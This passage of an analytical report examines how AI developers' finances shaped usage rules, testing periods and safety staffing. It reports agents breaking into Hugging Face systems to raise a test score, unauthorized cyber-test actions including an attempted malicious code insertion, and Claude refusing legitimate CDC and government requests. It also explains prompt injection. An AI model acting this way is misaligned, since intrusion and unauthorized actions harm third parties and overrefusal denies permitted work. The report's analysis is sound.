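| Company and date | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
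| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or espionage | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | A promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |

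OpenAI did not announce its change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The company said it wanted clearer rules. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy might have ruled this out. That is a fair point, but a narrow exception for defensive work would also have solved the problem. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the new wording could open the lucrative defense market, since soldiers could use the models to interpret data or write software without developing a weapon.

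Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. Much military work is lawful, but language models produce false information, and Khlaaf argued that their errors in warfare would harm more civilians.

Meta had less to gain directly, because its Llama models were free to use. According to NDTV, the exception let companies such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir use the models. *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) gives a better commercial explanation, which is that Meta wanted Washington to see freely available models as an American asset.

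Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited this, as GZERO Media notes, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the model. The ban therefore did more to hold back American contractors who obeyed it than foreign armies that did not.

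Google's old rule limited its own work as well as its customers'. The company adopted it in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The pledge was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025, but was gone less than a week later, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

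Politics probably mattered too. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a $100 billion profit in 2024, so a need for cash can't explain the change.

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI had received the full amount in one year, it would have equaled only about 1.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The contracts were more valuable for the access they gave to a much larger market, since a supplier that has passed the military's security checks can also sell to other agencies.

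### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also decided in November 2024 to offer Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Its terms allowed the agencies to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. But they prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

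In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was too important to lose, which is hard to reconcile with calling it too risky to use. Hegseth also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Amodei refused on February 26.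 The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

The contract was a small sacrifice for Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $50 million per half-year, which is 0.3% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because many large companies sell something to the military. But Anthropic had just raised $30 billion from investors and could afford a long fight. It kept growing during the dispute, and its third-quarter revenue was 12 times the figure a year earlier.

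Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of the labels. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. She noted that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block particular uses.

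On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read a 2018 law as covering any supplier that might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

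Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. The Pentagon could have dealt with this by choosing another supplier. The lawsuits were about the penalties, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to switch.

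The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being labeled a national security threat. A company could then lose money by *keeping* a usage rule, and one short of cash would find this threat much harder to resist than Anthropic did.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the label stays in place and keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems.

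Some investors supported Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the Omidyar Network, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility among its supporters. These groups invest partly for ethical reasons, so their support is weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders wanted.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf investment

Anthropic was less firm about whose money it would accept. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message from Amodei telling staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

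Amodei's reason was that Anthropic needed capital. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Companies rarely say so plainly that they are relaxing a principle because they need money. Amodei also warned that investors could gain soft power over a company by offering the prospect of more funding. Two months later, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

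The memo was about investors, not what customers could do with Claude, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms after taking the money. The company needed the capital to keep up with rivals that were already raising money in the Gulf, not to avoid running out of cash. A halt to the race would therefore have removed much of the reason for the compromise.

A bust that slowed the race might therefore make such compromises less necessary, but it would also leave developers with fewer investors. A government fund that could still invest large sums would have more influence over a developer that needed the money, and might use it to ask for a data center, early access to a model, or an exception to a usage rule.

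### OpenAI's plan for erotic chats

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. The company now wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Two months earlier, he had told the journalist Cleo Abram that the lack of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT was an example of OpenAI putting the world's interests ahead of winning.

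OpenAI had a commercial reason to change its policy. Altman made the announcement in the same month as the "Code Orange" memo, when the company was trying to increase daily use. OpenAI was also spending far more than it earned, but investors were still covering the difference.

OpenAI postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, the project had run into several problems:

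- **Training.** Models that had learned to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain. When engineers used data that included such content, the models also described illegal acts that were difficult to filter out.
- **Mental health.** Advisers feared that erotic chats would encourage unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death.
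- **Mission.** Some employees could not see how the feature would help OpenAI benefit humanity.
- **Investors.** Some asked why the company should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

OpenAI also had no reliable way to keep children out. It planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior, but the system had an error rate of more than 10%, according to Business Today. OpenAI said the system performed in line with industry standards, but if it mistook one teenager in ten for an adult, a million out of every 10 million teenage users could reach the erotic material. A stricter threshold would admit fewer teenagers but lock out more adults.

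The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but it is hard to be sure because OpenAI had several good reasons to stop. The company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing and closing projects outside its main business, including its video app Sora. The prospect of a listing encouraged OpenAI to sell more ads, but in this case it probably made the company more cautious.

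OpenAI had not revived its plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT by early December 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the company had set no release date but had not cancelled the idea. OpenAI has tightened its rules for younger users. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that in August the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for every user it identifies as under 18, which uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

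### Grok's sexual images

Elon Musk's company xAI was far more permissive with its chatbot, Grok. In the summer of 2025 it added a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" setting for generating videos. Musk presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered censored. Grok also had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and looser rules were an easy way to stand out.

In late December 2025 people began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs on Musk's social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

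X responded first by limiting most image requests to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made requesters easier to trace, but it also made a harmful feature a benefit of subscribing. X then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. After a safety fix, users could still produce sexualized images of people without their consent, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*.

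Axios reports that the scandal alarmed OpenAI's investors, which probably made OpenAI more careful. The scandal did less immediate damage to xAI's own funding. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in early January, while the images were spreading, and became part of SpaceX a month later. The investors had probably agreed to the round before the scandal grew, and they may have cared more about Musk and xAI's data centers than about Grok's rules. Still, investors may overlook a scandal at one company that they would punish at another.

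### Money and motives

The table sets out each company's finances at the time of these decisions, the reason it gave, and the most plausible alternative.

| Decision | Finances at the time | Stated reason | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI relaxes its military ban, 2024 | Loss-making, but Microsoft had invested $13bn | Clearer rules and useful security work | Access to the defense market |
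| Meta exempts US agencies, 2024 | Profit of $15.7bn in the previous quarter | Supporting American security | Winning political support for open models |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Profit of $100bn in 2024 | Democracies should lead in AI | A new president and competition for government contracts |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment, 2025 | Loss-making and growing fast | Capital to stay at the frontier | None needed, since the reason is already financial |
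| OpenAI announces erotic chats, 2025 | Spending well above revenue, with ample funding | Treating adults like adults | Pressure to increase use |
| xAI allows sexual content, 2025 | Burned $7.8bn in nine months, with ample funding | Less censorship | A need to stand out from larger rivals |
| Anthropic keeps two military limits, 2026 | Had just raised $30bn | Claude's unreliability and gaps in the law | Its reputation with staff and customers |
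| OpenAI shelves erotic chats, 2026 | Loss-making and considering a listing | More research into the effects | Lawsuits and investors' doubts |

None of these companies was close to running out of money. Two of the three that relaxed their military rules were among the most profitable in the world, so government demand and politics explain those changes better than financial need does. OpenAI and xAI depended more on investors and had reason to seek more users, but their investors were still willing to fund them.

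We therefore have no clear case of a frontier developer loosening a usage rule to survive. This is weak evidence that a bust would be harmless, because no frontier developer has yet had to choose between its rules and its survival. The companies changed their rules fairly easily even when they were not forced to.

### When a looser rule is a better rule

A developer that has never served a particular kind of customer has to guess at the risks, so it may sensibly start with a ban that is too broad. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which had restrictions meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. Few people would call this change a safety failure, since the restrictions were keeping disease experts from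 doing their jobs.

There are similar arguments for the other changes. OpenAI's old ban could have excluded work that protects civilian software, and Meta's ban did little to stop the Chinese researchers. Many adults want to read or write erotica, and if a chatbot refuses, they may turn to an app with fewer safeguards. If they do, loose rules at a careful company could do less harm than strict ones.

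But a company that wants more revenue will find these arguments convincing whether or not they are right. Outsiders can look at which prohibitions it keeps. A correction should allow the useful work that the old rule blocked and still prohibit the most dangerous uses. Anthropic's terms for the military did this, and OpenAI's 2024 policy partly did, since it continued to prohibit weapons development. Google replaced its entire list of prohibited applications with oversight, which is harder for outsiders to check.

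A company should also be able to show that its safeguards work before it relaxes the rule. OpenAI had a reasonable case for letting adults choose erotic chats, but it announced them before it could tell adults from children. The checks worked, but late: OpenAI delayed the launch and eventually shelved the feature.

### When investors want looser rules

Investors care about the extra profit from a looser rule and about what a scandal would do to the rest of the company. Suppose the change would add *e* to yearly profit, and *r* is the discount rate. If there is a chance *p* of a scandal that would cost the company *L* in value, shareholders gain from the change when

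*e* / *r* > *p* × *L*

Suppose erotic chats would earn OpenAI $500 million a year in profit, but with a 20% chance of a scandal that cut the company's value by 5%. At a discount rate of 10%, the profits are worth $5 billion today. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the expected loss is about $8.5 billion, so shareholders should object. A small app company worth $5 million might earn $500,000 a year from the same feature, which is worth $5 million today. Even if a scandal would destroy the company, a 20% chance of one is an expected loss of only $1 million, so its owners should go ahead.

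This fits what happened when investors objected to a product that would add little to OpenAI's revenue and could damage the rest of its business. Futurist Tracey Follows, quoted in Axios, expects smaller, more entrepreneurial companies to take over the market that OpenAI and its main competitors are leaving. Companion apps are already moving toward that market.

A bust would change several parts of the calculation. If it only halved OpenAI's value, the expected loss from a scandal would fall to $4.3 billion and the feature would become worth launching. If it also doubled the discount rate to 20%, the profits would be worth only $2.5 billion, and shareholders would object again. So even a severe fall in a developer's value would not necessarily make its investors favor looser rules. The danger is greater if the developer may fail within months, because its shareholders have little left to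 lose and need the revenue immediately.

Military work differs because a company can also lose value by refusing a government's terms. Hegseth's threat gave Anthropic much more to lose by keeping its limits, and a company with fewer private customers might have given in. A bust would make governments more important as customers, because their budgets do not depend on what investors think of AI. Investors would then have more reason to push companies to accept whatever terms those governments wanted.

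The calculation also leaves out harm to people who do not own shares, unless it leads to lawsuits, regulatory action or bad publicity. That applies to a woman whose photograph Grok has altered, or a civilian endangered by an unreliable weapon.

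## Faster launches, shorter testing and cuts to safety staff

When Google dropped its pledge on weapons, anyone could compare the old web page with the new one. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer tested a model for three months or a week. A company under pressure can therefore shorten testing without attracting much notice, and launching earlier brings in revenue sooner. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly cut its testing from months to days, and some of its rivals published safety reports late, though none of these companies was short of money. Evidence on what companies cut when they want to save money comes from the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023.

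### From a trained model to a release

Before the public can use a newly trained model, the developer's staff test it, outside specialists may test it too, and engineers fix some of the problems found. The company then publishes a report, usually called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many tests, including checks of whether users could trick the model into breaking its rules (a jailbreak), whether it obeyed restrictions and warnings, and whether it admitted that a search tool was broken. The UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research also evaluated the model.

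| Step | What it can catch | How a company could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Dangerous skills, jailbreaks, false statements, disobedience | Run only automated tests, or test an unfinished version |
| Outside evaluation | Problems that staff missed or had reasons to play down | Give outsiders a few days, or limited access |
| Fixes and retesting | Repairs that fail or cause new faults | Skip the second round of tests |
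| Published report | Errors that other researchers can spot, and broken promises | Publish late, leave out results, or publish nothing |

Computers can run many of these tests in hours, so less time does not always mean less testing. But people need time to invent new attacks, and rare failures take many trials to find. Suppose a model deletes a user's files by mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and staff can run and check 1,000 realistic tasks a day. After a week, they would have only an even chance of seeing the fault. After a month, the chance would be 95%. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would delete someone's files about 100 times a day.

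Reports can also contain mistakes. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after the date on the Astra card, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's health scores because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It sets no minimum testing period, so it makes skipping the report harder than rushing the work behind it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

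### Why agents raise the stakes

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user may notice the bad answer before acting on it. An agent acts by itself. It may have the user's passwords or be logged in to their email, and it often reads text written by strangers, such as web pages and incoming messages.

This exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can mistake the attacker's instructions for the user's. If the agent can also send messages, it might pass on private information. Longer testing can measure this weakness, but developers have not found a complete fix.

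Anthropic released its browser agent in stages in 2025 as it reduced a known security problem. In August, it offered an early version of Claude for the Chrome browser to 1,000 subscribers. In its own tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, and in December it opened the product to all paying subscribers. It acknowledged that even 1% was a meaningful risk. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 users could expect to succeed against 100 of them.

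OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and immediately offered its agent to paying subscribers. The next day its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as an "unsolved security problem". OpenAI had added safeguards, such as preventing the agent from downloading files and pausing it on sensitive sites like banks. It had also offered a similar agent inside ChatGPT since July, so the launch was less abrupt than it looks. Still, Anthropic's slower release exposed far fewer people while the defenses were at their weakest. Both companies had ample funding, so competition to establish their browser agents explains their willingness to accept the risk better than a need for cash does.

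A company can also turn an existing model into a riskier product by giving it more freedom. In late September 2026, OpenAI covered its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, in an appendix to the Astra card. Tests of the underlying model remain useful, but a product that runs all day has more opportunities to go wrong than one that runs only to answer a question.

Agents can cause harm even during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and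 OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Developers therefore need secure test systems as well as enough time for testing, and a company cutting costs could skimp on both.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The main evidence of shorter testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the accounts of eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, which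 could miss faults that the last stage of training had introduced.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, and GPT-4 is a demanding comparison because it was such a large advance on earlier models. But automation cannot fully explain why testers thought they had too little time. The report attributed the hurry to competition. OpenAI could easily have paid for more testing, since it had just arranged to raise up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation.

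Missing reports are easier to verify than short tests. In 2025:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

A late report prevents outsiders from finding a problem before millions of people use the model, though it does not prove that the company tested too little. Reports also vary in content. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's system card for that model omitted many things that Anthropic's cards include.

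Competition sometimes leads companies to launch models earlier than planned. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 in late December 2025 or early January 2026, but launched it earlier in December, after the "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI may have finished its tests early or skipped some, and the earlier date alone doesn't show which.

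Outside tests of a finished product can reveal more. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT's responses before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play but some other protections had worsened. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk". That rating is a judgment, and Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but the missing alerts are a specific failure that OpenAI could have found with a few test accounts.

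OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published the same day as the institute's assessment, October 7, includes separate tests for users under 18. Small changes in scores on such tests can matter a lot. If a model's pass rate fell from 98% to 96%, it would fail twice as often. Testers would need about 1,100 prompts per version to detect that change reliably. They would also have to compare the new model with the one it replaces, because even a high score can be lower than the old model's.

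### Clauses about what rivals do

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require before release. OpenAI revised its version, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, days after the report on shorter testing. The new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported. OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements", on four conditions:

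1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release has changed the risk.
2. It judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It announces the change publicly.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework.

The argument for the clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. For instance, within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The conditions are also meaningful, especially the promise to announce any change.

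But the fourth condition alone would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. The second condition should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A second dangerous model could also add more risk than a developer expects, because it gives criminals another system to try.

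Other developers have made similar allowances. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month, so it was responding to rivals rather than to a shortage of money.

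These clauses could matter more in a bust. A developer close to failure has the most to gain from releasing a system without proper safeguards. Rivals with plenty of cash could then cite that release as a reason to lower their own standards, so one company's financial trouble could weaken safety across the industry.

### What technology companies cut in 2022 and 2023

Technology shares fell sharply in 2022 as interest rates rose, and many companies cut staff. If managers see safety work as easy to postpone, we would expect them to have cut it more deeply than other work.

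| Company | Cuts across the company | Cuts to safety and ethics staff | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About 80% of employees by April 2023 | 30% of trust and safety staff, including contractors, by May 2023 | Losing money, with $13bn of takeover debt |
| Meta | 11,000 jobs in November 2022 (13%), then about 10,000 more | Closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people | Profit of $23bn in 2022 |
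| Microsoft | 10,000 jobs (just under 5%) | Closed its ethics and society team, which had shrunk to about seven people | Profit of $73bn in the year to June 2022 |
| Twitch | Just over 400 jobs | Closed its ethical AI team | Owned by Amazon |

Twitter is the only clear case of cash pressure. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, partly with large loans, and justified the first layoffs by saying that it was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter later gave staff numbers to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Trust and safety staff fell by about 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The cut across the whole company was 80%, but that figure covers employees, while most of the trust and safety staff were contractors. Among its own employees, Twitter cut content moderators by about half and safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55.

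So Twitter does not seem to have singled out safety, at least by these numbers. Even so, the regulator found that the company took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Musk also wanted looser moderation on principle, so the debt cannot explain all of the cuts.

Microsoft cut its ethics team more deeply than the rest of the company, though it had no financial need to. The newsletter Platformer reported that a Microsoft executive told the team in October 2022 that senior management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams. Twitch likewise made its product teams responsible for questions of bias. Product teams can do this work well if they have the expertise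 and the power to block a launch, but they also have deadlines to meet.

Meta was highly profitable too, though its share price had fallen by almost two-thirds in 2022 and its investors wanted lower costs. It said at the time that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, so a team of two dozen was a tiny fraction of them. The teams that Meta and Microsoft disbanded entirely were small groups that advised others about future harms, whereas moderators dealt with problems that users, advertisers and regulators could already see.

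If AI developers behaved the same way in a bust, they would probably keep the tests they need for a launch and cut research into problems that may arise later. OpenAI's preference for projects with a horizon of about six months also suggests this. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). However, the closure doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed the team's members, and the company was growing quickly at the time.

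### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Commercial pressure has not always led to faster launches. In August 2026 OpenAI was behind its revenue target and hoping to list its shares, but it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later, at least 24 days after news of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. The breach at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had probably made OpenAI's managers more aware of the danger.

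Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On November 30, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks.

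Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the technology companies cut safety staff.

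Anthropic's shares had started trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company could have afforded the delay without that money. Its computing for research and future models cost about $2.2 billion every six weeks in the first half of 2026. Even if all that capacity had stood idle for six weeks, the loss would have been about 1.5% of the reserves and credit that Anthropic had before the sale. Selling new models six weeks later would also cost it little, though losing customers to a rival that had not waited could cost far more.

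The listing may also have helped because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after trading began, when bad news could no longer lower the price it got for its shares. Yet investors seemed untroubled, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The rise is weak evidence that shareholders reward caution, because some may have expected Amodei's proposals for regulation to hold back competitors, or been reacting to rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

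Anthropic had also begun to slow down before the listing, making temporary changes to its pace of development in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but no substitute for "predictable, verifiable pacing". Later that month, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. That matters because a leader can wait at less risk than a company that is trying to catch up. Anthropic's delay is therefore good evidence that a rich, leading developer can be cautious, but weak evidence about one that is short of money and behind.

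Some employees think longer delays may be necessary. Axios reported on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report relied on insiders and does not establish how common these views are, but a researcher named Marks made similar comments publicly in September. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

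A model can still be dangerous when it is only used internally, as Anthropic told Axios. In August its staff were already heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested internally. Holding a model back is also expensive, because the developer has paid to train it and cannot sell access. A company with large reserves can bear that cost for months, but one running out of cash might have to choose between releasing the model before it is ready and giving up training models of that size.

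## Whether business customers push AI firms toward safety

Anthropic could afford to delay its next model partly because businesses were paying it billions of dollars a quarter. Its leaders argue that these customers also give the company a commercial reason to be careful. If they are right, a bust that left AI firms dependent on business contracts could make AI safer.

A bank that uses AI to check loan documents loses money if the model misreads them, leaks them or stops working. It will therefore pay more for a model that is accurate, secure and predictable, and some safety work gives a model these qualities. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Dario Amodei told Fortune. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said, "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*).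 In a sales sheet, Anthropic promises customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines".

TechRadar reports that Dario Amodei has contrasted selling to businesses with relying on engagement and advertising. An employer wants its staff to finish their work, so it does not want a chatbot that keeps them talking.

A developer that charges by use earns more from a wasteful model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, so an agent that writes two million tokens to finish a job brings in $100, while one that needs half as many brings in $50. Business customers can at least see the waste on their bills. Anthropic cut the price of reusing text the model had already processed by 75% on the day it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

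Some business customers do want engagement. A developer that supplies a companion app, for example, earns more when the app's users chat for longer.

### How much safety customers will pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of the argument. One developer supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money or reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce accidents by training the model on more safety data. An agency's cost per sale is

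cost = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

*N* is the amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much accidents add to that cost when there is little data, and *β* is how quickly the cost of accidents falls as data increases. If *β* is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the cost of accidents.

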